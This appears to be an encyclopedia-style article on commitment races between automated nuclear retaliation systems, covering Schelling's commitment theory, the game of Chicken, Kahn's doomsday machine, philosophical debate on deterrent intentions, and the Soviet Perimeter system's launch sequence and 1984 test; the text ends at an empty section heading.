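# Commitment races between opposing automated retaliation systems

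## Threats, credibility and the game of Chicken

An automated retaliation system combines sensors, a decision rule and launch channels, and can carry out a threatened military response with little or no further human input. The best-known example is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War so that its nuclear forces could retaliate after an attack that killed its leaders. Such a system is meant to address a weakness in ordinary threats. A government that would ruin itself by carrying out a threat has good reason not to, and its enemy can work that out. Automating the response removes, or appears to remove, the government's chance to change its mind.

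A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later option to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling contributed most to the theory of commitment, writing in the 1950s and 1960s with the nuclear arms race in mind. Commitments can keep the peace, but rivals can also make commitments that conflict. Theorists call it a commitment race when rivals each hurry to bind themselves before learning what the other has done.

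### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to respond to it. Compellence means using a threat to force an act, such as withdrawing troops or handing over an island. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no settled term for this more active kind of threat.

Deterrence and compellence differ in who has to act. To deter, a state can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, leaving the opponent to decide whether to set it off. To compel, it has to start something, or commit itself to starting something, and set a deadline. Schelling illustrates the difference with a car parked across a road. The driver who parked it need do nothing more, but a driver who wants it moved has to approach too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver time to get clear.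 A compellent demand is also harder to state, since "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give another reason why compellence is harder than deterrence. Everyone can see when the target of a compellent threat gives in, while a state that refrains from attacking can always say it never meant to attack. They also separate threats of punishment from threats of denial, which promise to make an attack fail. Automated retaliation is a threat of punishment, since it does nothing to stop the first missile.

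### Why a self-destructive threat is hard to believe

The credibility of a threat is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out. Schelling observed that nobody doubted the United States would fight for California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would launch missiles to defend France. Doing so would have invited a Soviet strike on American cities. Such a threat is easy to make and may prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, carrying out the threat only adds to the losses. The Soviets could therefore expect American leaders to reconsider and find a way to offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

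Game theorists later formalised this point. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that some Nash equilibria rest on threats that players would never carry out, because the definition covers only the moves players actually make. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame perfection, removes many of these equilibria by requiring each strategy to be optimal from every point the game could reach, including the point just after a threat has failed.

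A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. Pedestrians stop trucks by walking out in front of them, although they have far more to lose than the drivers. The difficulty is getting the other side to believe the threat. Schelling's remedy was for the threatening side to get into a position where it could not fail to react, or where failing to react would do it too much harm. The American garrison in West Berlin, about 7,000 soldiers, could not have held off the Red Army. Schelling argued that its function was to die in a way that made it impossible for the American government to stand aside. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Swiss soldiers had carried a similar instruction since April 1940.

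Leaders have also tried to make retaliation seem automatic by saying it would be. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Kennedy declared in October 1962 that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would require a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought such declarations had some effect. He judged that Kennedy's must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a single warhead had gone off. But he doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep appearing impetuous. The threat from a device that fired by itself would not depend on anyone's temperament. The extreme case is the doomsday machine, which would destroy its owner along with everyone else.

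### The parts of an automated retaliation system

Sensors collect evidence that the event to be punished has occurred. The trigger is the set of conditions under which the system retaliates. A launch channel carries the order, or the authority to give it, to the weapons. An override, if there is one, lets people stop the system after switching it on.

Dead Hand had recognisable versions of most of these parts. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. A system that leaves the final step to a person is in automated mode. In automatic mode, the machine completes the sequence itself once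 someone has switched it on and its conditions are met.

The trigger is hard to set because a sensitive one raises the chance of retaliation for something that has not happened, while a coarse one encourages the opponent to act just below the threshold. Schelling compared the problem to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems to break the rule. Few governments would want to start a war over drunken soldiers wandering across a border, so a workable trigger has to tolerate some violations, and an opponent can test how many.

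The override is the obvious protection against a false trigger, but an enemy who knows of it can again wonder whether the leaders will use it. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that the deterring government had neglected to close off. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that automation never eliminates human choice, since people design the system, activate it and may be able to call it off. They argue that it still leaves less to human choice than public threats, hair-trigger alerts or delegation to junior officers, because those all require somebody to decide to launch, while a computer takes account of the consequences of nuclear war only if its programmers made it do so.

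### Chicken

The standard model for a contest of this kind is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Each would like the other to swerve, and for both of them a crash is the worst outcome. The drivers can equally be two states that both want the same island, where standing firm means sending troops. With one set of numbers, the row player's payoff first:

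| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| **Stand firm** | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

If one state expects the other to stand firm, it yields, because yielding costs it 1 and fighting costs it 10. If it expects the other to yield, it does better by standing firm, which brings +1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomisation), each with one side standing firm and the other yielding. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, although it spares both sides any loss, because either could gain by standing firm instead.

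In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each side randomises between standing firm and yielding. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent stands firm. Standing firm then yields an average payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10), or 1 − 11*p*, and yielding gives −*p*. A player will randomise only when the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 0.1. Each side therefore stands firm 10% of the time, and they collide 1% of the time. Each expects −0.1, slightly less than the 0 it would get if both yielded.

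According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, any visible asymmetry between the sides may determine which equilibrium they reach, since both may come to expect that the side with more to gain will stand firm. Without one, the mixed equilibrium looks more plausible, and the Academy concludes from it that limiting the winner's gain and improving the loser's outcome lower the risk of war. In the game above, raising the loser's payoff from −1 to 0 cuts the chance of collision from 1% to about 0.8%. Halving the winner's gain instead cuts it to about 0.3%.

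Players are more cautious when the crash is worse. If the loss from a collision is 1,000 instead of 10, each side stands firm only once in a thousand plays, and they collide once in a million. This restraint comes entirely from players who can still choose to swerve, so the result is less reassuring for nuclear powers than it looks.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the strategist Herman Kahn described a way to win at Chicken (reproduced in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*). The skilful player gets into the car drunk and wearing very dark glasses, then throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is at full speed. Schelling (1956) had already set out the principle behind this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A party can gain by giving up its own freedom of choice, because the other side then has to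 adjust.

In the table, throwing away the wheel deletes the "yield" row. The other driver now chooses between −1 and −10, so he swerves, and the committed driver gets +1.

This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go while there is still room to swerve. If he does not see it and still stands firm 10% of the time, the committed driver expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as without the commitment, so committing gains him nothing. Schelling called a commitment that the other party cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". By the calculation that gave the mixed equilibrium, a driver does better to yield once he puts the chance of meeting a firm opponent above 10%, so a threat that is probably a bluff can still work if the crash is bad enough.

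The Globe and Mail notes that Kahn attached two conditions to throwing out the steering wheel. The other driver must be watching, and he must not be throwing out his own wheel at the same time. If both drivers do it, neither can swerve, and the only outcome left in the table is a crash (−10, −10).

Schwartz and Horowitz apply the same logic to automated launch. Switching on the system corresponds to throwing out the steering wheel, and is supposed to make the opponent back down.

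### Compatible and incompatible commitments

Whether it is dangerous for both sides to commit themselves depends on what they commit to. Two commitments are compatible if both parties can act in a way that triggers neither. Two states can both commit to "I will strike you if you strike me", for example, because neither has to strike. But if both say "I will never give up this island" about the same island, one of them must break its word or they must fight.

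The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a case in which commitment keeps the peace. One country commits itself to mobilise if and only if the other does. The other sees this and stays at home, because mobilising would make a collision certain. Retaliation can deter without being certain. With the payoffs above, an aggressor facing retaliation with probability *r* has an expected payoff of 1 − 11*r*, which is negative when *r* exceeds 1/11.

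That slack matters because some opponents cannot be deterred. Against one who attacks regardless, the defender loses 10 if retaliation is certain, but about 1.8 on average if the chance of retaliation is one in eleven. If making no threat means losing 1, the certain threat is worth adopting only when the chance of facing such an opponent is below 10%, and the probabilistic threat only when it is below 55%. This kind of reasoning underlies Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, and it is an argument against a machine that always fires. The risk of mistakes is another, because retaliation after a false trigger is a real attack on the side that suffers it and can set off a second system that is working perfectly.

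In the peaceful case, the Academy's example also gives the first country only two options, a retaliatory commitment or none. If the country could make any commitment, it would do better under these payoffs by committing to take the island, which would give it +1 instead of 0.

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding to show what happens when both parties commit themselves. A buyer can vow to pay no more than $16,000 for a house, or the seller can vow to take no less than $19,000. If they bargain face to face, whoever vows first gets their price. If they bargain by letter and each vow takes effect on signature, both may sign before either letter arrives. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred either price to no sale.

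People do not always fall into this trap. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of players divide 12 euros, with one player making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In one version, both could first bind themselves, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share. The paper's preferred theoretical prediction was that the player receiving the offer would hold out for 10 euros. Instead, both players mostly committed to about half, and in the later rounds almost nothing was lost to impasse. But 12 euros have an obvious midpoint, so both players can commit to half and get it. In the island game, the only moderate outcome is for both sides to yield, and either side can gain by standing firm instead.

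Calling a threat deterrent also does not make it compatible with the other side's. If two states each consider the same island already theirs, each can describe its threat as purely defensive, but the two threats still cannot both be honoured. An automated system could use the same launch channels to retaliate for a nuclear attack or to enforce a claim to the island. If nuclear explosions on home soil trigger it, it can coexist with a rival's identical system for as long as both sets of sensors work. If each state's system is instead triggered by the other's landing on the disputed island, the first state to land troops sets off the war.

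## The doomsday-machine argument for automatic retaliation

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the purest form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. He imagined that for $10 billion a country could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would put it out of an enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought that, barring "such things as coding errors", this looked like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would also kill his own population.

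Kahn meant the machine as a caricature. The orthodox view in 1960 was that any nuclear war would be all-out, automatic and unstoppable, and he wanted to show what a policy built on that view would look like. He also sketched a version for lesser offences, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer with good information would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, followed by "a rather hectic race" to publish a code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

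Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine is closer to real strategy than the doomsday machine. It ensures that an attack automatically leads the two countries to destroy each other. Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy, says Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is as frightening and inexorable as a weapon can be. It is persuasive because even an unsophisticated opponent can understand what it does, and at $10 billion it is cheap for a complete defence policy. Kahn also granted, in a clause reproduced in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, that the machine would minimise accidents and miscalculations, presumably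 because everyone would take such care around it.

The doomsday machine fails on control. Kahn objected that if deterrence broke down, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders the trigger instead of a computer would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any NATO government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a machine. He had once worried that some colonel would draft a formal requirement for the device, and was surprised to find almost everybody against it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in those years, later wrote that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built such a system or ever would. But Kahn's main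 explanation, apart from moral and political revulsion, was that both superpowers were fairly content with the world as it stood, which gives no assurance about a government with less to lose.

### The argument step by step

The case for the machine has four premises and a conclusion.

1. After a devastating attack, a leader would not retaliate, because retaliation would only add to the destruction.
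2. The enemy knows this, so an ordinary threat of retaliation does not stop him.
3. A machine, once switched on, does not reconsider.
4. The enemy knows that the machine exists and what sets it off.
5. Therefore the enemy does not attack.

The argument applies equally to a less extravagant device that would launch the owner's existing missiles. Kahn believed that leaders would hold back from retaliating. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, he wrote that a nation "does not destroy itself in cold blood". If a president's anger eased long enough for him to think, he would see that nothing could undo the damage, and revenge might seem less sensible than making the best of a bad situation.

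### Whether a leader would carry out the threat

Philosophers took up this problem in the 1970s and 1980s and disagreed about whether a rational leader would hold back. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) described what he called a special deterrent situation. A defender faces a terrible and unjust offence, and can probably prevent it only by genuinely intending to inflict comparable harm on innocent people. The intention would very likely work, but if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. Kavka's example is a superpower that fears its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, and recognises that its retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people.

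Kavka drew three paradoxes from this situation:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Intentions usually matter only because they lead to actions, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens.
- A rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention, even though forming it would be right. Rational people intend what they think they have reason to do, and this leader already knows that the reasons against retaliating will be conclusive. Gritting his teeth and making a vow does not change them.
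- Such a leader may therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, for instance through some programme of re-education, until he becomes a person who would retaliate.

One way around this problem is to give a machine control over retaliation. Kavka noted that strategists consider handing control to two kinds of "retaliation-agents": people known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines programmed to punish it automatically. A third kind is the defender's own corrupted future self, which can serve when no vengeful officer or machine is available.

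The machine also changes what the defender does wrong, if he does anything wrong. Kavka distinguished deliberately risking killing, as when someone drives a patient to hospital at an unsafe speed, from risking deliberately killing, as when a mild youth joins a violent gang. A leader who corrupts himself risks deliberately killing, like the gang member, while one who switches on a machine is closer to the driver, because he will not later have to decide to kill anyone. The machine may spare his character, but it doesn't make the people in the other country any safer.

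Kavka expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, because deterrence depends only on what the wrongdoer believes and bluffing is often enough. By the same reasoning, a state that can bluff convincingly doesn't need a doomsday machine to deter an attack.

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation for its deterrent effect, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. Someone who accepts deterrent policies, he wrote, "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". On this view the argument for the machine fails, because a rational leader who had sincerely adopted the threat would carry it out, and an enemy who understood that would already be deterred. Dworkin (1985) argued similarly in *Nuclear Intentions* that a legitimate threat needs no separate moral justification when the time comes to carry it out.

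David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that Gauthier had treated two actions as one. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so it is consistent to call the first right and the second wrong. Lewis conceded that perhaps nobody can implant an intention without also implanting a desire to fulfil it, in which case fulfilling it would serve a desire the person really has. But if that desire clashes with everything else the person wants, he argued, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

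Lewis has the stronger argument. A threat is useful because the enemy expects it to be carried out, and that benefit is gone once the enemy has attacked. Gauthier's theory later moved in this direction. According to MacIntosh (2022), the 1984 version held that fulfilling both threats and assurances was rational, while a 1994 version kept only assurances, such as a promise to cooperate with someone who cooperates in return. A person who keeps such a promise can still end up better off than if he had made none, while a state that carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never threatened. MacIntosh argues that fulfilling either can be rational, but only if the person revises his aims so that fulfilling the intention would serve them. For a leader considering nuclear retaliation, this revision looks much like Kavka's self-corruption.

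The gap that the machine is supposed to fill is possible, but Lewis doubted that it exists in practice, and this is the more damaging objection. He argued that after an attack, a commander would know that there had been many nuclear explosions and roughly where some of them had been, but not how much of his country would survive the fallout, economic disruption and disease, or how many weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy some of those weapons or stop the war before everything was lost, but it might also provoke a further attack that could have been avoided. Lewis thought that launching it could well be the right choice, and that no leader would ever knowingly face a choice between pure vengeance and restraint. If so, a leader might retaliate for reasons other than vengeance, and an enemy would have to take that possibility into account.

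### What the enemy knows and what the machine adds

An enemy can attack with confidence only if he is nearly certain that the leader would not retaliate. With the payoffs used above for Chicken, any chance of retaliation above one in eleven deters him. An argument about what rational leaders would do is a weak basis for such certainty. Lewis pointed out that an enemy cannot know what a government intends, or be sure that it would not do something worse when angry. He added that the American arsenal of the late 1940s, though small by later standards, had seemed a convincing deterrent to Stalin. Kahn also thought that an enemy could never rule out a launch made "accidentally, irresponsibly, or in desperation" (quoted in Wohlstetter).

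A machine built without an override will retaliate as programmed if its hardware survives. But it will also retaliate after a false alarm, and it cannot adjust for circumstances its programmers left out. Kahn's computer, for example, counts explosions over the United States. It would destroy the Earth if a third country set off five bombs there, and do nothing if the Soviet Union stopped at four.

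The machine deters only those who know about it. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which parodied Kahn's device, depends on this, because the Soviets switch on their doomsday machine before telling anyone. The Soviet Union also kept its real system, Perimeter, secret. Proving that a machine exists and cannot be switched off is much harder than announcing it.

Even if all four premises hold, some enemies will attack. A leader may be deranged or may wrongly believe that he is already under attack. The machine itself may also provoke him. Kahn observed that some people would find building a doomsday machine more provoking than an attack. Elsewhere he warned against making an opponent so anxious that he concludes, in words Wohlstetter quotes, "better a fearful end than an endless fear". The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that an enemy who knows about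 the machine and can weigh the consequences is less likely to attack. Whether that reduction justifies the machine depends on how likely he was to attack before and on the machine's drawbacks.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", which works without a leader willing to destroy the world or a machine to do it for him. The threatening side takes a step that makes general war more likely, such as sending troops into a contested city, rather than promising to start one. What happens next is partly outside its control. A rational leader can make this threat because he need only accept some risk of catastrophe, whereas the owner of a doomsday machine must make catastrophe certain if the enemy attacks.

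The risk can also be matched to the offence. A risk of war of about 1% is enough to deter a provocation worth a tenth as much to the aggressor as the prize in Chicken. Kahn's criminal code has no such scale, since every violation on the list is punished by the end of the world. Kahn himself saw the advantage of a small risk, writing in a remark Wohlstetter includes that while criminals might respond better to certain, small punishments, nations may respond better to a small risk of utter destruction.

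A designer could program the machine to retaliate with only some probability. A 10% chance of firing after it detects an attack is just enough to deter an aggressor with the Chicken payoffs, and it cuts the rate of false retaliation by 90%. The owner would want a higher chance, perhaps 25%, in case he had underestimated how much the aggressor hoped to gain.

Schelling's threat still differs from such a machine in its timing. In a crisis, the danger grows while both sides hold out, and either can end it by giving way. A retaliation machine runs its lottery after the attack, when nobody can avert the war by conceding. But a state that relies on crises to frighten its opponents risks war in each one, and ten crises with a 1% chance of war each carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one war.

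### What one system costs its owner

A small calculation can weigh the machine's harm against its benefit. Suppose the probability of an enemy attack is 1% a year without the machine and 0.1% with it. Suppose also that the loss from an attack is 1 if there is no machine and 2 if the machine fires, because its launch adds to the destruction and invites more in return. The loss from a false trigger is also 2, because it starts a nuclear war in peacetime.

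Without the machine, the expected loss is 1% × 1, or 0.01 a year. With it, the expected loss is 0.1% × 2 from real attacks, plus *f* × 2 from false triggers, where *f* is their yearly probability. The machine pays only if

0.002 + 2*f* < 0.01,

which means that *f* must be below 0.4% a year. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how narrow the margin can be.

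| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable rate of false triggers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% a year |
| The machine deters every attack | 0.5% a year |
| Loss if the machine fires is 5 | 0.1% a year |
| Loss if the machine fires is 10 | zero |
| Risk of attack without the machine is 0.2% a year | zero |

Perfect deterrence hardly strengthens the case for the machine, because false triggers already accounted for most of the tolerable loss. A more destructive response weakens it greatly. If the end of humanity is at least ten times as bad as an ordinary nuclear attack, Kahn's original machine does not benefit its owner even with flawless sensors. A state that is already fairly safe has almost nothing to gain from the machine. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a December 1960 article on accidental war, Schelling called for forces that could survive an attack and so need not go off "when the lights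 start flashing". Such forces lower the risk of attack without adding false triggers, and every reduction in that risk makes the machine harder to justify.

A rate of 0.4% a year gives an 18% chance of at least one false launch over fifty years. An operating record alone could not establish that a machine's rate was that low, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 750 years without a false trigger. Engineers can test with simulated attacks, but only for the failures they have thought of.

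Ordinary people seem to have had a similar intuition. Kahn asked audiences to choose between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Wohlstetter reports that most preferred the vulnerable system.

### The trigger as a classifier

Requiring more evidence before the machine retaliates lowers both its rate of false triggers and its chance of responding to a real attack. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) studies this trade-off with tools that engineers first developed for radar. His model is of an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate, but the same mathematics would apply to four independent sensors feeding one computer.

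Let *R* be the probability of retaliation after an attack, and *F* the probability of retaliation without one. An aggressor gains *B* if nobody retaliates and loses *C* if somebody does, so the expected gain from an attack is (1 − *R*)*B* − *RC*. The aggressor attacks only if this is positive, which means *R* is less than *B*/(*B* + *C*). Raising the number of votes needed for retaliation lowers both *R* and *F*. Plotting *R* against *F* for every possible threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect system would be at the corner where *R* is 1 and *F* is 0.

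In Aambø's most favourable case, each of four voters recognises a real attack 85% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. His formulas then give these results:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø chooses the threshold with the largest difference between *R* and *F*, called Youden's *J*. Here that threshold is two votes out of four. He tried 14 combinations of accuracy and error, and with equal votes the best threshold was usually two. On average, this rule retaliated after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one case in which the voters were little better than guessing. A single decision-maker performed worst of the seven voting schemes he compared.

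Youden's *J* gives missed and false retaliation equal weight, which is a poor fit for nuclear weapons. The percentages in the table apply each time the voters have to judge, while the break-even limit of 0.4% applies to a whole year. If two votes are needed, one ambiguous incident a year would put the machine over that limit. If three are needed, it could face eight a year and stay within the limit. At the average error rate of 12%, it could face only one incident in thirty years.

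Even when all four voters must agree, retaliation follows 52% of real attacks. By Aambø's condition, that is enough to deter any aggressor whose possible gain is no larger than his possible loss. Few governments could gain anything they value more than their own country, so a machine built for deterrence can miss many attacks and still serve its purpose, for the same reason that Schelling's threat can work with only a risk of war.

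These figures depend on the voters making their mistakes independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in a real scenario. If four voters each err 5% of the time independently, they will all be wrong together about once in 160,000 occasions. If one fault can mislead all of them, they could all be wrong as often as once in twenty. American warning systems had a shared fault in June 1980. Borning (1987) describes how false indications of a missile attack sent bomber crews to their aircraft, and did so again three days later. Investigators traced both alerts to one failed chip in a computer that relayed warning data to several headquarters. The headquarters received conflicting information, which a strict voting rule might have caught, but a different fault could have sent them all the same false information. People called off the first alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

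### Binding the signal and leaving the response free

Even a machine with perfect sensors can make war more likely. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses a defender who holds something that a challenger wants. The defender knows whether it is worth a war to him, but the challenger does not. The defender can "burn money" by paying in advance for something visible, such as a military exercise. Or he can "tie his hands" by accepting a penalty that applies only if he backs down when challenged. Automatic retaliation is an extreme form of hand-tying, since it makes backing down impossible.

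If the penalty for backing down can be made large enough, tying hands gives the defender the better result. It can work by discouraging bluffs, because a defender who expects to back down will not risk the penalty. It can also work by making a defender fight who would otherwise concede. This deters more challengers, but some attack whatever response they expect, and then that defender goes to war.

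The numbers behind one of the paper's illustrations show the size of the effect. The prize is worth 3 to a resolute defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one. A defender wins a war 60% of the time, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1.5. War is therefore worth 0.3 to the resolute defender and −1.02 to the irresolute one, while conceding is worth 0 to both. A third of challengers attack even if they are sure the defender will fight. The calculation here assumes that the two kinds of defender are equally common and, going beyond the paper's illustration, that the penalty for backing down exceeds 1.02.

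| | Burning money | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of war | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Defender's average payoff | 0.78 | 1.15 |

Tying hands halves the number of challenges and doubles the number of wars. The defender still prefers it because he keeps the prize more often, and for him that outweighs the extra fighting.

Sawada and colleagues propose instead that the defender commit to a rule about which signal he will send in each case, before he learns how much the prize will matter to him. He remains free to fight or concede. Ordinarily, a resolute state has to spend 0.53 in this example to make imitation unattractive. Under the rule, any visible difference between signals is enough, and the cheapest one available costs 0.1. The defender's average payoff rises to 1.00, and the chance of war stays at one in six.

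The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a signal. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, the expected burden is smaller when only an irresolute defender has to bear it, so doing nothing becomes the sign of resolve.

The paper suggests that laws or automated algorithms could enforce such rules. An algorithm might assess the state's resolve and then order costly measures, or expend ammunition without hurting anyone. The American DEFCON system, which ties alert levels to planned measures, already has some features of such a system. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned colleagues that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces relaxed their alert.

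If a state can tie its hands only weakly, so that bluffing remains possible, committed signalling gives it a better payoff and a lower risk of war. If it can tie them tightly, as a reliable retaliation machine would, it gets a better payoff by doing so, even though war may become more likely. The model does not include false triggers, which are a much stronger argument against a machine that launches missiles than against one that fires ammunition into an empty range.

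One weakness of committed signalling is that an irresolute government must let the algorithm reveal that the government will not fight, just when it has a strong reason to interfere. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can alter its plan or intervene in the algorithm to future research. It is also unclear how a computer could measure how much a government cares about an island without relying on the government's own account.

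## Perimeter: what the Soviet system automated and why

Kahn's doomsday machine would replace leaders who might choose not to retaliate. The Soviet planners who designed Perimeter worried instead that their leaders would be dead. Only a few people could order a nuclear launch, so a decapitation strike, an attack that kills those people or cuts them off, might leave thousands of working missiles without instructions. Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s, and the system went on duty in January 1985, according to the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*

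Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist. The journalist David Hoffman writes in an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich was given the job of perfecting the system in 1984, when it was in trouble. In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously shared details with Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, who made the system public. Later writers have relied heavily on both men, so agreement among the published accounts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

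### From warning to launch

The fullest description of the sequence is in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's arsenal. Combined with Podvig's later writing, it gives these steps:

1. Satellites detect missile launches from American territory or from certain parts of the oceans, and radars confirm them. Duty officers at the General Staff and the air defence command assess the signal. If the number of detections passes a certain minimum, the signal may go to the top without their confirmation.
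2. The country's leader, as supreme commander, consults the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff over a dedicated network called Kazbek. He can then issue the preliminary command. This connects the links of the command system and makes it possible to transmit a launch order, but it launches nothing.
3. Officers in the central and reserve command posts wait for the launch order.
4. If no order arrives, a command post can act alone on two conditions. Its equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the leadership, and sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
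5. The command post launches command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the authorisation codes.
6. Missiles that have survived in their silos receive the broadcast and launch without any action by their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers.

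The leadership gives up its monopoly on the launch decision when it issues the preliminary command. According to the chapter, a command post cannot retaliate on its own unless the supreme commander has authorised it beforehand, most probably when he issued the preliminary command. If missiles from a nearby submarine killed him first, the officers in the bunkers would have no authority to launch. Perimeter therefore made a decapitation strike harder but did not rule it out. The chapter says a leader could issue the preliminary command early in a crisis, before any warning of attack. This would remove the remaining vulnerability, and the system would stay armed for as long as the crisis lasted.

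The designers built the system to let officers fight a nuclear war without the leader, but other safeguards prevented him from starting one alone. Nobody could issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent its "missile attack" signal. There would be no such signal before a first strike, so staff at the central command post would have had to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

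Each of the two conditions for acting alone guards against a different mistake. A dead communications link may only be a technical fault, and a nuclear explosion may be an accident that living leaders can investigate. But the conditions are not independent, because a single warhead that hit Moscow could kill the leadership and set off the sensors. If the preliminary command had already gone out, the bunker could receive the same evidence from one stray missile as from the start of an all-out attack, unless the sensors require several explosions.

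### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union launched two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart in an exercise of Perimeter, according to Blair's New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). American intelligence tracked the launches, which looked like an unremarkable test. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details.

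The General Staff began the exercise by activating the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes, without which lower ranks normally cannot launch missiles, and it enabled the station to operate without further instructions. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The command missile was a modified SS-20, which normally carried nuclear warheads. Once within radio range of missile bases in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order from space. An SS-18 there left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

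The SS-18 was one of the most destructive weapons in the Soviet arsenal. Smith notes in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that it could carry either one 24-megaton warhead, with about 2,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, or eight smaller warheads.

The exercise showed that a launch order could travel thousands of kilometres by radio and fire a missile without its crew. It provided much less evidence of how the system determines that a war has begun, because it could at most simulate an attack on the Soviet Union and the deaths of its General Staff. The automated launch channel is also the part of the system that the various accounts describe in nearly the same way.

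### Who makes the final decision

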